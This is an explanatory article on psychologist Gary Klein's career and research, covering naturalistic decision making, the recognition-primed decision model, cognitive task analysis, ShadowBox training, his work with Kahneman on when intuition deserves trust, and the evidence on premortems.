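# Gary Klein: from expert decision making to human-AI systems

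## Who is Gary Klein, and how did his career run?

Gary Klein (born 1944) is an American research psychologist who studies how experienced people, such as fire commanders, nurses and military officers, make decisions when time is short and information is poor. He helped found naturalistic decision making, the study of how people make such decisions in real, high-stakes settings. His best-known ideas are the recognition-primed decision model, which describes how experts settle on a workable action without comparing alternatives, and the premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and lists the reasons. Later in his career, he also studied how people come to understand AI systems.

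### From the university to the Air Force

Klein earned his doctorate in experimental psychology at the University of Pittsburgh in 1969 and was an assistant professor at Oakland University in Rochester, Michigan, from 1970 to 1974. He also spent a few years as an associate professor at Wilberforce University in Ohio. That post is hard to date because *Fellow Profile*, Klein's career summary for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, omits it and goes straight from Oakland to the US Air Force in 1974.

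His new employer was the Air Force Human Resources Laboratory at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 meant that pilots had to do more of their training in simulators, so the question of how pilots become experts, and whether they can do so in an artificial environment, was no longer only academic. Training courses usually split a skill into small parts and taught each part to a set standard. In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, Klein and MacGregor (1988) grant that this method teaches basic skills cheaply to large numbers of people. They argue that it fails at high levels of skill because expertise can't be divided into parts that an instructor can list and test.

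In *Gary Klein*, a 2013 interview, the business blogger Bob Morris asked Klein who had most shaped his development. Klein named "three D's": the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Adriaan de Groot and Karl Duncker. He read Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do*, a critique of artificial intelligence, around 1976, midway through his Air Force years. He thought its objections also applied to the psychology of the day, which treated thinking as a kind of information processing. He calls the book the turning point of his career because it suggested that someone could build a different psychology of thought. He learned how to study experts respectfully from de Groot, who studied chess grandmasters. Duncker gave him a framework for problem solving from the Gestalt school, which held that people solve a problem by coming to see its structure differently.

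### Klein Associates and its successors

In 1978 Klein left the Air Force and founded a research company, Klein Associates, in Ohio. He had never worked in a company, and he told Morris he was lucky to get through the first seven years. The firm relied on research contracts, many of them military, and had grown to 37 people when Applied Research Associates bought it in 2005. Klein stayed on as a senior scientist in the division that the sale created.

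By his own account, Klein next joined MacroCognition LLC, a small research firm, in 2009, but he lists his job at Applied Research Associates as continuing alongside it. Science News' *Gary Klein*, which introduces an article about his 2009 book, still calls him chief scientist at Applied Research Associates. He most likely held both positions for a time, and it is unclear exactly when he left Applied Research Associates.

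He then started ShadowBox LLC, which trains people in judgment and decision skills, and he is its chief scientist. The company's own biography, ShadowBox's *Gary Klein*, dates the founding to 2014. Farnam Street's *Gary Klein*, the page for a podcast interview, gives 2015, but the company is the better authority on its own founding.

### Naturalistic decision making

For its first decade, Klein Associates worked on questions that had no common name. Most decision research took place in laboratories and dealt with choice. Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly's opening chapter in Klein, Orasanu and colleagues' *Decision Making in Action* (1993) calls the object of that research the "decision event," in which one person surveys a known, fixed set of alternatives, weighs the likely consequences of each against stable goals, and picks the best.

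They apply this description to a fire in a four-storey apartment building. The commander sees no smoke at the front, walks round the side, and looks through a basement window to find a laundry chute burning. He sends crews to the first and second floors to fight the fire from above. They report that it has already passed them, and smoke is now pouring from the eaves. He calls in a second unit and tells his crews to stop fighting the fire and search for people. Everyone gets out, though the building is gutted. On the decision-event view, the commander would list his options (send crews to the basement, send them to the roof, evacuate the residents, call for help), rate each one on scales such as lives saved and risk to the crew, weight the scales by importance, and choose the option with the highest combined score. Instead, he learns something new about the fire from each action and switches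 partway through from fighting it to rescuing people, so it is hard to point to a single moment of choice.

Orasanu and Connolly list eight features that mark such settings and that laboratory studies often leave out:

- ill-structured problems
- uncertain, changing environments
- shifting, ill-defined or competing goals
- actions whose results feed into the next action
- time stress
- high stakes
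- several people with a part in the decision
- organisational goals and norms

They do not offer the list as a strict definition, and they expect few situations to be extreme on all eight. They add that the people studied should know the work well.

Their case for leaving the laboratory rests partly on laboratory findings that did not hold in real settings. In one study they cite, judges and parole officers recommended different sentences in a simulation than in the courtroom, because the simulation omitted things that mattered to them in real cases. But researchers have less control in the field, since they cannot hold everything constant at a real fire and vary one factor. The 1993 volume's editors evidently took this problem seriously, because they gave a chapter to Michael Doherty, who weighed the two approaches from a laboratory scientist's perspective.

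Klein (2008) writes in *Naturalistic Decision Making* that by 1989 researchers had shown fairly clearly that people did not decide by drawing up options and comparing them on common scales, or by attaching probabilities and values to outcomes. Nobody had found out what people did instead. He adds that training courses and decision aids built on formal models had not improved decisions, and that people in the field found them cumbersome and did not adopt them.

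The Army was already looking for something more useful. Its Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences began a programme on planning and decision making in 1985 and paid for the work of several of the researchers involved. The Navy became interested in 1988, after the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down.

The Army institute then sponsored a workshop in Dayton, Ohio, on 25–27 September 1989, which Klein Associates organised. More than thirty people came from universities, private firms, NASA and the military. The fields they studied included tactical command, medicine, weather forecasting, nuclear power plants and executive planning. They discussed chapter outlines that the organisers had sent round beforehand instead of presenting papers, and the 1993 book grew out of those discussions. One participant, Raanan Lipshitz,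 counted nine models of real-world decision making that different researchers had developed in parallel. These included Klein's model, Jens Rasmussen's, which separated behaviour based on skill, on rules and on knowledge, and Kenneth Hammond's, which placed decisions on a scale from intuitive to analytical. Klein recalls that the researchers had separately reached similar conclusions: people used experience to categorise a situation quickly, and the category suggested what to do.

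The founding was therefore shared. Orasanu, then at the Army institute and later at NASA, has a particularly strong claim. She set out the key features of the approach at Dayton, according to a later chapter also titled *Naturalistic Decision Making*, and Klein helped her pioneer the movement, according to ShadowBox's biography of him. The field still has no formal society and continues through its meetings, the eleventh of which was held in Marseille in 2013.

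### Cognitive task analysis and one interview

Experts find much of what they know hard to put into words, so researchers can't learn what a fire commander noticed just by asking for the rules of the job. Cognitive task analysis covers interview and observation methods that bring out the knowledge and judgments behind skilled work. Klein's main contribution to it is the critical decision method, an interview that takes an expert back through one difficult incident, decision by decision. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) presents it as a variant of the critical incident technique, which J. C. Flanagan published in 1954, with added questions about perception and judgment. The *Critical Decision Method* page on Klein's website dates the method to 1988, the year of his report with MacGregor, but it came out of studies of firefighters that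 Klein's team had begun to report in 1985.

Klein and MacGregor print their interview guide for city fire commanders and a finished account of one incident. The account is a narrative and doesn't list the chief's answer to each question, but together the guide and the account show how an interview runs.

The interview takes about two hours. The interviewer explains the purpose, notes the officer's experience, and asks for a recent incident that tested him as a commander. Risk to life, unusual methods and mistakes all make an incident more useful. The chief in this case chose his first tanker fire, which had happened eighteen months earlier. A tanker truck with a full load of jet fuel had overturned and caught fire on a motorway ramp in the morning rush hour, about fifty feet from a second tanker.

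The officer next tells the whole story, with as few interruptions as possible. The dispatcher had told this chief only that a tractor-trailer was involved, and had given the wrong location. The chief saw a column of black smoke elsewhere and drove towards it. He saw that the tank had split lengthwise and felt relieved, because an explosion was less likely than if it had broken in half. He helped move the injured driver away and asked him what the truck was carrying. Then he radioed for a rescue unit, for police to stop the traffic, and for a unit that could spray foam.

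The interviewer goes back over the story to build a timeline. Order and rough duration matter more than clock time. In this case, the chief reached the scene within two minutes of the call and took about thirty seconds to size it up and question the driver. The chief then waited about fifteen minutes for water from the hydrant and needed more than an hour to contain the fire.

Once the timeline is in place, the interviewer asks how the officer understood the situation and where that understanding changed. The questions cover which cues mattered, what he expected to happen and what he was trying to achieve. In this incident, the obvious moment to ask about comes late. The foam was working and the chief thought he had the fire under control when a storm sewer behind him exploded into flame. He realised that burning fuel had entered the sewers and that he could no longer manage the incident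 alone. He called another alarm and put the next chief to arrive in charge of the sewers.

The last set of questions concerns decision points, the moments when someone could reasonably have acted differently. This chief refused to let his crews advance until protective streams of water were in place. The guide's questions about such a decision cover what other options the officer considered, how he chose this one, what experience it required, how much time pressure he felt on a scale of one to four, and how a less experienced officer might have gone wrong. The last question is perhaps the cleverest, because it helps experts describe knowledge they no longer notice they have.

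Researchers can turn the results into a list of cues, a record of how the expert's understanding of the situation changed, or a set of stories. Klein's team used interviews with paramedics to make a training video about the early signs of a heart attack. In another project, case studies of data analysts persuaded a sponsor to drop a plan for an expert system, a program meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment.

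The method depends on the expert's memory and on the researcher's interpretation of what the expert says. Klein and MacGregor write that people seem to remember such incidents well even after a year, but they report no test of this. They call the analysis of decision points "largely inferential" and admit that cues are hardest to recover for fast, recognition-based decisions, the kind that interested Klein most.

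### ShadowBox training

An interview can draw out what an expert knows, but teaching it to others usually takes more of the expert's time, and there are seldom enough experts. Klein addresses that shortage with ShadowBox, a method that Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised for a master's thesis in 2008. Klein met Hintze that September and later adapted the method so that it could run without an expert in the room.

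Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, describe the procedure:

1. The trainee reads a realistic scenario, which stops at a decision point.
2. The trainee ranks a short list of options, usually three to six. These may be actions, but also goals to put first, cues to watch or information to seek.
3. The trainee writes down the reasons for the ranking. The small box provided for this gave the method its name.
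4. The trainee sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options, and why. Where the experts disagreed, a minority view appears as well.
5. The trainee writes down what the experts noticed that he or she had missed, and the scenario continues.

Hintze ran the first test himself. Fourteen newly promoted fire officers worked through four scenarios with expert feedback, and fifteen worked through them without it. On the last scenario, the group with feedback averaged 86.9 for agreement with the experts, compared with 73.6 for the group without it. Hintze did not adjust for any difference between the groups at the start.

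Klein and Borders tested a version for soldiers and Marines, with funding from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. It was meant to teach troops to deal with civilians without making enemies of them. They used cognitive task analysis to develop the content. Interviews with 19 police officers and 22 military personnel suggested that those who dealt with civilians well treated each encounter as a chance to gain trust.

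In the first evaluation, Marines at two bases spent about three hours on four scenarios. Twenty-nine received the experts' rankings and reasons as feedback, and 31 did not (the abstract gives a total of 59, not 60). The score was the share of decision points at which a Marine's first choice matched the panel's. The average score of the group with feedback rose from 0.46 on the first scenario to 0.59 on the fourth. The group without feedback scored 0.44 on the fourth, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = .02). About half of each group took the scenarios in reverse order, so an easy final scenario cannot explain the gain.

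The headline figure of 28% is the relative increase from 0.46 to 0.59, a rise of 13 percentage points. Klein and Borders also give 28% for the gap between the groups, but 0.59 is about 34% higher than 0.44. Results varied a lot between individuals. Of the 29 Marines with feedback, 20 improved and eight got worse, while 14 of the 31 without it improved.

In the second evaluation, 30 Army second lieutenants completed the same scenarios on tablets, taking 47 minutes on average. Agreement rose from 0.48 to 0.58, a relative gain of 21% (p = .04). This evidence is weaker because there was no comparison group and everyone took the scenarios in the same order.

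A larger problem is how the Marines were scored. Klein and Borders began with eight experts and dropped five because their answers did not fit the trust-building approach, so the Marines were learning to agree with three people chosen for holding a particular view. That view may well be right, and the programme was meant to teach it, but agreeing with it does not show that a Marine would handle a tense crowd better. Klein and Borders say they do not know how the scores translate to the job. The comparison is also flawed, because they describe random assignment at each base, but every Marine who received feedback came from Camp Lejeune, while the others came from both Lejeune and Camp Pendleton. They checked for a difference between the bases and found none. Both men worked for companies with a stake in the method, which is another reason to want an outside test that measures performance on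 the job.

### The books

Klein has written for researchers and for general readers, and the subjects of his books follow the course of his work.

| Year | Book | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | *Decision Making in Action* (edited with Orasanu, Calderwood and Zsambok) | The new field's models and methods |
| 1997 | *Naturalistic Decision Making* (edited with Zsambok) | Further research in the field |
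| 1998 | *Sources of Power* | How experienced people decide |
| 2001 | *Linking Expertise and Naturalistic Decision Making* (edited with Salas) | The field's ties to research on expertise |
| 2004 | *The Power of Intuition* | Using and training intuition at work |
| 2006 | *Working Minds* (with Crandall and Hoffman) | A practical guide to cognitive task analysis |
| 2009 | *Streetlights and Shadows* | Where common advice on good thinking fails in complex situations |
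| 2013 | *Seeing What Others Don't* | How people arrive at insights |
| 2022 | *Snapshots of the Mind* | Short essays on thinking and deciding |

The 2013 book moves furthest from decisions under pressure. Klein collected 120 accounts of people who came to see something in a new way and sorted them by what triggered the change: a connection between ideas, a coincidence, a curious event, a contradiction, or the desperation of being stuck. He told Morris that better performance requires both fewer errors and more insights. He thinks organisations put nearly all their effort into reducing errors, and that the checklists and documentation rules they use to do this can get in the way of discovery.

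## How do experienced people decide under pressure, and when can they be trusted?

Klein's account of expert decisions began in 1985, when his company interviewed fire commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco first presented the results at a conference in 1986 and reported them in full in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988). They had expected a commander short of time to compare only two options instead of a long list. They thought this idea was radical, but it turned out to be too cautious.

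### The fireground study

The team approached ten fire departments, and seven took part. Using an early version of the critical decision method, the team interviewed 26 officers about 32 incidents that had tested the officers' skill. The officers had 23 years of experience on average, and all had at least 12.

The researchers then searched the accounts for decision points and found 156. Officers often couldn't think of any alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done and sometimes suggested an option themselves. By the officers' estimates, 78% of the decisions took less than a minute.

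The team sorted the decisions by how the officer reached them. At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do. At 11, the situation was unfamiliar and the officer had to invent a response. Officers consciously compared options at only 18 points, or 12% (the report's discussion section gives 16).

Eight of those 18 comparisons come from one event, a fire at an oil pumping station that took a week to contain. The local chiefs had never seen anything like it. They argued over what to do for two days, spent a third day just planning, and made real progress only after they brought in consultants who had fought such fires before. Officers compared options at 8 of 22 decision points at the pumping station (about 36%), but at only 10 of 134 in the other incidents (about 7%). This contrast is some of the study's best evidence that recognition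 depends on experience, although the chiefs at the pumping station decided mostly in groups, and group discussion may also bring out alternatives.

The team had also expected officers to reason from particular past fires, but found only three cases. In one, a commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another billboard that had collapsed, and moved the crowd back. The officers had fought so many similar fires that most individual cases had merged into general types.

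### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein built the recognition-primed decision model from these results. The model starts when an experienced person recognises a type of situation. From this, they know which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what to expect next, and what action is typical.

In his chapter of a 1993 volume he co-edited, Klein identifies the goal, cue, expectation and typical action in the laundry-chute fire. The commander first thought that a fire had just started in a vertical shaft. His goal was to put it out before it spread, and the cue he needed was how far up the shaft it had climbed. He expected his crews to get above it in time, and the typical action was to attack it from there. When he saw smoke under the eaves, he realised this was a different type of fire, and all four changed. The goal became rescue, and the front stairs, which had hardly mattered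 before, became the main way out.

Klein's diagram of the model has three versions:

1. **Simple match.** The person recognises the situation and takes the typical action.
2. **Developing a course of action.** The person first runs a mental simulation of the action, imagining step by step how it would play out. If it works, the person goes ahead. If it has a flaw, the person repairs it, or drops it and tries the next most typical action.
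3. **Complex strategy.** The situation is unfamiliar or stops behaving as expected, so the person looks for more information and reassesses it before settling on an action.

One rescue in the fireground report shows a commander mentally simulating his options. A woman was hanging, barely conscious, from the supports of a road sign on a motorway overpass, while two firefighters held on to her. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front, but she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew, while fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. He next considered a rescue strap and rejected it for the same reasons. He tried to think of another way to use the strap, but found none simple enough to talk his crew through. Finally, he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves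 to a ladder, which fastens from behind with one buckle. He imagined using it, saw that it would work, and sent for it. He decided in less than a minute and never compared one option with another.

The woman then slipped through the belt, which was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he could have secured her with a plain rope. Formally comparing his options might not have helped him, because he hadn't thought of the rope.

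Klein's best-known example of a violated expectation appears in the same report and again in *Sources of Power*, where he calls it "The Sixth Sense." A lieutenant led a hose crew into a one-storey house with a fire in the kitchen at the back. It looked like an ordinary house fire, so the crew took the typical action and sprayed the flames. The lieutenant expected them to die down, but they didn't, so he pulled back and then tried again. He noticed that the house was getting very hot and was strangely quiet. He didn't know what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement directly below them, which explained why the water had done so little and how the house could be both so hot and so quiet.

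The lieutenant put his decision down to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he sensed danger because the heat, noise and effect of water didn't match as they do in an ordinary house fire. This is plausible, but it is the researchers' inference, not something the lieutenant reported.

The model owes a good deal to Herbert Simon, who argued in 1955 that people "satisfice," meaning that they take the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Klein and his co-authors thought Simon had not explained how people find an option that works without generating and checking many. They argued that experience makes the first option a good one. This also sets the model apart from other accounts of how people save effort. In Amos Tversky's "elimination by aspects," for example, a person starts with several options and applies one test after another, removing those that fail,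 until one option remains. That takes time, and the remaining option may still be unacceptable. A commander who considers one option at a time always has something ready to do if time runs out.

### Evidence beyond the first study

Klein's 1993 chapter brings together later studies that counted how often people relied on recognition in difficult cases.

| Group | Decision points | Decided by recognition |
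|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders (the original study) | 156 | 80% |
| Expert fire commanders | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The original figure is much higher than the rest, partly because it includes trivial decisions. The second study of fire commanders counted only non-routine command decisions, and experts used recognition for 58% of them. The coding rule was unfavorable to the recognition model, because it classed a decision as "analytical" if there was any sign that someone had contrasted two options, even if they soon gave up the comparison. Even so, a fair summary is that experienced people rely on recognition for somewhat more than half of their hard decisions and compare options for many of the others.

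The two groups below 50% are the least experienced, as the model would predict. However, the gap between expert and novice fire commanders is based on only 81 decisions and could easily be due to chance. The engineers relied on recognition 60% of the time even though they were under no time pressure, so time pressure alone can't explain the pattern. The kind of decision also matters. Wildfire commanders used recognition for 56% of decisions about fighting the fire but only 39% of decisions about the organisation, such as whether to relieve someone of command.

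Chess offers a test that does not depend on players' recollections, because they write down every move. In 1988, Roberta Calderwood, Klein and Beth Crandall studied how time pressure affects the quality of moves by players of different skill. Strict time limits had little effect on the experts, as would be expected if strong players mainly recognise good moves rather than calculate them. Calculation still matters, since even grandmasters play less well in rapid games than in full-length ones.

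### Objections

The fireground data are recollections, and 11 of the 32 incidents were more than three years old. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson also argued in 1977 that people are poor at reporting their own mental processes. Klein's team replied that they asked officers what they had seen, heard and thought at a particular moment, rather than simply asking why they had done something. They added that officers firmly denied comparing options even when the questions steered them towards saying they had.

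The interviewers had expected officers to compare options, which is a good answer to the charge that officers were telling them what they wanted to hear. It is a weaker answer to the worry about memory, because an officer who considered a second option for two seconds could easily have forgotten it. Klein and his co-authors accept that their data are not "firm evidence" for the model and present it as a hypothesis.

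The team that proposed the model also coded the incidents, which took three to seven hours each. They did not formally check whether two coders would agree. A later check by Taynor, Crandall and Wiggins found agreement of 87% to 94%, which shows that coders can apply the categories consistently but not that the recollections are accurate.

Another difficulty is that commanders might compare options without being aware of it. Klein replied in 1993 that nobody can prove that something isn't happening, so the burden of proof lies with those who believe in the hidden comparison. His argument is reasonable, but the model is still hard to refute from interviews. Because it allows for acting on an option, repairing it, dropping it and rethinking the situation, it fits almost any account in which a person considers one option at a time. Lipshitz, in the same volume, wanted researchers to replace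 broad terms such as "matching" and "recognizing typicality" with more specific descriptions of what people do.

The model predicts that an expert's first idea will usually be workable, which researchers can test without asking anyone to remember an emergency. If experts' first ideas were no better than a random pick from the available options, the model's central claim would be wrong. In 1995, Klein and three colleagues studied how chess players generate options in a laboratory setting.

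Some of the criticism came from inside the field. In *Taking Stock Of Naturalistic Decision Making*, Lipshitz, Klein and Orasanu (2001) wrote that the field still needed more empirical research and more rigorous research, and that researchers had yet to validate its prescriptive models, which tell people how they should decide.

### Military use

The Army's research institute paid for the fireground study as part of its work on decision aids for battlefield staff. The institute's technical director, Edgar Johnson, wrote in the foreword that the study had validated the approach, a stronger claim than Klein and his colleagues made. He added that the results had been used in further research with staff officers in training at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas.

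Klein and colleagues proposed that training for urgent decisions should build officers' ability to recognise situations, instead of drilling them in rating options. They also expected that decision aids listing options would go unused or make hurried decisions worse, while aids that helped a commander understand the situation would improve those decisions. They put this forward as a hypothesis to test.

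Klein did not want anyone to teach the model itself, because it describes what people already do. He also thought that some military tasks call for analysis. Staff drawing up a battle order need a plan quickly, and a workable one will do, but predicting the enemy's next move requires finding the worst thing the enemy could do. In his 1993 volume with colleagues, Klein wrote that relying on recognition for such predictions can lead to "tunnel vision and self-deception."

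The evidence from these years doesn't show whether the Army benefited from this work. The study of tank platoon leaders counted how often the cadets used different ways of deciding, which can't show whether training based on the model leads to better decisions.

### When intuition deserves trust

The fireground study has a similar limit because it examined how officers decided, not whether they were right, though the researchers did find errors of judgement in some of the incidents. Klein took up the question of accuracy with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had won a Nobel Prize in economics partly for his research on errors of judgement. After several years of discussion, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they had expected to disagree on many issues but agreed on most.

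Klein and Kahneman had started from opposite experiences. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions fast. Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army in the 1950s. He felt sure he could tell how each would perform, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. His feeling of certainty persisted anyway, and he named it the "illusion of validity." He had also read Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies, in which simple statistical formulas nearly always predicted outcomes better than clinicians did.

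The two camps also judge experts by different standards. Researchers in Klein's field usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and compare other practitioners with them. Kahneman's camp compares experts with the best prediction a formula can make from the same information. An experienced clinician can therefore predict more accurately than every novice but less accurately than the formula, in which case both camps' assessments are correct.

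Kahneman and Klein adopt Simon's definition of skilled intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation calls up something the expert has learned. Two conditions follow:

- The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues. A building about to collapse probably gives some sign of it. A share price gives no such sign, because if public information could predict it, the price would already have moved.
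- The person must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter found in 1993 that some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. The researchers identified the nurses' cues through careful interviews. Some cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and a colleague checked the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme.

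Political forecasters fail the first condition. Philip Tetlock's long study of experts, published in 2005, found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of people who read the newspapers. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

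For a wider list of occupations, they cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau. It found expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. It found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks but not others.

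Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will do well but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap. Even firefighters face fires their experience has not prepared them for, as the chiefs at the pumping station did. A job title is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular judgement deserves trust. Confidence is a poor guide too, because a mistaken intuition can feel just like a sound one. Kahneman and Klein advise looking at the environment and at the person's history of learning it. The advice is sensible but can be hard to apply in advance. Nobody knew how badly the political experts would do until Tetlock had studied them for some fifteen years.

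*Expertise in Decision Making*, a handbook chapter by Larrick and Feiler, describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but develops only under certain conditions. Kahneman and Klein still differed over how often those conditions fail and what to do when that happens. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgement with formulas or other mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and people did better in eight. Both men accept that formulas do better where cues are weak, because a formula applies them consistently and people don't. They also agree that a formula needs similar past cases, a measurable outcome and conditions unlikely to change.

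Kahneman tends to see an organisation's resistance to such methods as an obstacle to overcome, whereas Klein sees it as a reason to doubt the methods. Both like the premortem, which uses experts' own knowledge to check their overconfidence. Kahneman later wrote on the website Edge that psychology needed more people like Klein, but that he still thought Klein was "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition." He added that Klein dislikes the word "bias."

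## What is a premortem, and does it work?

Kahneman and Klein disagreed about how far to trust experts, but both liked the premortem. There is good evidence that it lowers people's confidence in a plan, and some evidence that it helps them find more reasons it might fail. There is very little evidence about whether their projects turn out better.

### The procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, a short article for the *Harvard Business Review*, describes these steps:

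1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For the next few minutes, each person works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager. They keep going, with a different reason each time, until the team has recorded them all.
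5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem, the leader assumes the plan has already failed and asks what went wrong, rather than asking what might go wrong, as in an ordinary review.

One of Klein's examples is a project to supply new algorithms to military air-campaign planners. One team member had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting. When he was asked to explain the project's imagined failure, he said that one of the algorithms wouldn't fit easily on some of the laptops used in the field, and that the software would take hours to run when users needed quick results. The developers already had a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted the shortcut, and Klein reports that the project went on to be highly successful.

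The premortem got both the critic and the developers to speak up. But it's impossible to know whether someone would have noticed the laptop problem a week later anyway.

### Where it came from

The premortem began as a regular practice at Klein Associates. McDermott (2023) recalls attending a kickoff meeting there as a new graduate, about twenty years earlier, where Klein described a future in which the project had failed and asked everyone to explain why. Klein had already written about the exercise in *Sources of Power* (1998).

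A premortem reverses the mental simulation in Klein's model of expert decisions, because the team starts from an imagined failure and works backwards to its cause. In the 2007 article, Klein connects the method to research on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened.

Klein claims that the method works mainly because people think of more reasons for a failure when they treat it as a fact, and because the exercise makes it safe to disagree.

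### Does assuming failure bring more reasons to mind?

Klein bases the first claim on a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%." Many people have repeated the figure, but the study measured only how many reasons participants gave. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, they gave about 30% more when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the study doesn't support the word "correctly", and the extra reasons may have been trivial.

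The comparison behind the 30% figure also changes two things at once, because an event that has already happened is both in the past and certain. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016), in a handbook chapter on reducing bias, emphasise the shift in time. They write that people looking back on a failure, even an imaginary one, tend to see causes they miss when looking ahead. Their example is a home buyer in 2015 who imagines it is 2035 and asks why the house is now worth less than it cost. Collins's description puts more weight on certainty, as did Klein and two colleagues when they later tested the premortem. The 30% figure can't show which change matters. If certainty is what matters, a leader could tell the team that the plan is bound to fail, without asking them to imagine looking back from the future.

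Later comparisons of the number of reasons had mixed results. In one, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, and those who used a premortem did not list significantly more reasons than those who imagined a worst-case scenario. In another, 82 people worked on a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons.

The best evidence on the quality of the reasons comes from a 2016 trial by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, which Collins describes in detail. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, randomly assigned them to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. Every team received the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, and had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

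A panel of senior academics then scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more of these risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. Because the scenario was based on a real project, the panel could also check for serious risks that the original project had missed, and the premortem teams were better at spotting these.

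This result comes much closer than the 1989 study to supporting Klein's claim about identifying reasons correctly. But it comes from a single trial with only about twenty teams, which compared premortems with brainstorming, not with the formal risk reviews that many large projects already use.

### Does it lower confidence?

Klein and two colleagues ran the first direct test of how a premortem affects confidence in a plan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The study had five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only.

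Collins reports that confidence fell about twice as far after the premortem as after either kind of list. The comparison with the cons-only list is the most informative, because those students were also looking for problems. The larger drop after the premortem suggests that treating the failure as certain matters. Veinott and colleagues credited both the certainty and the focus on reasons for failure.

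The students then suggested solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group. That rise is reasonable if the solutions were good, but nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show whether the students ended up with a more accurate view of it.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) used a much simpler plan, in which a university told its computer users to change their passwords within five days of a possible security breach. They divided 53 students into three groups. One imagined that the plan had completely failed, another imagined that it had completely succeeded, and the third did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two (p = .024). The students who imagined success also looked back on an outcome they treated as certain, but their confidence did not differ from the unrelated-task group's. Certainty and hindsight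 therefore don't seem to lower confidence unless people are explaining a failure.

The largest set of tests is less favorable to premortems. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, run with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer on a total of 2,345 people. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set health goals, or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem on their own performance. Others imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no such exercise.

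The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, though part of that gap may exist because imagining success raises confidence. The premortem also made people more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less likely to blame their own skill or effort. When participants then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction, those who had done a premortem were no more likely to take it.

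These participants were individuals thinking about their own results, whereas Klein designed the premortem for teams reviewing a shared plan. A colleague can point out a cause that the person responsible would rather not see, so teams may be less inclined to blame bad luck, though no one has shown this. Klein has also complained about how others use the method. The page for a Capital Allocators podcast interview, *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, introduces "Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid," a paper he wrote with two former investors about the misuse of premortems on Wall Street. Some users surely do get it wrong, but a defender could dismiss almost any poor result as misuse, so trials are more useful when researchers state exactly which of Klein's steps they followed.

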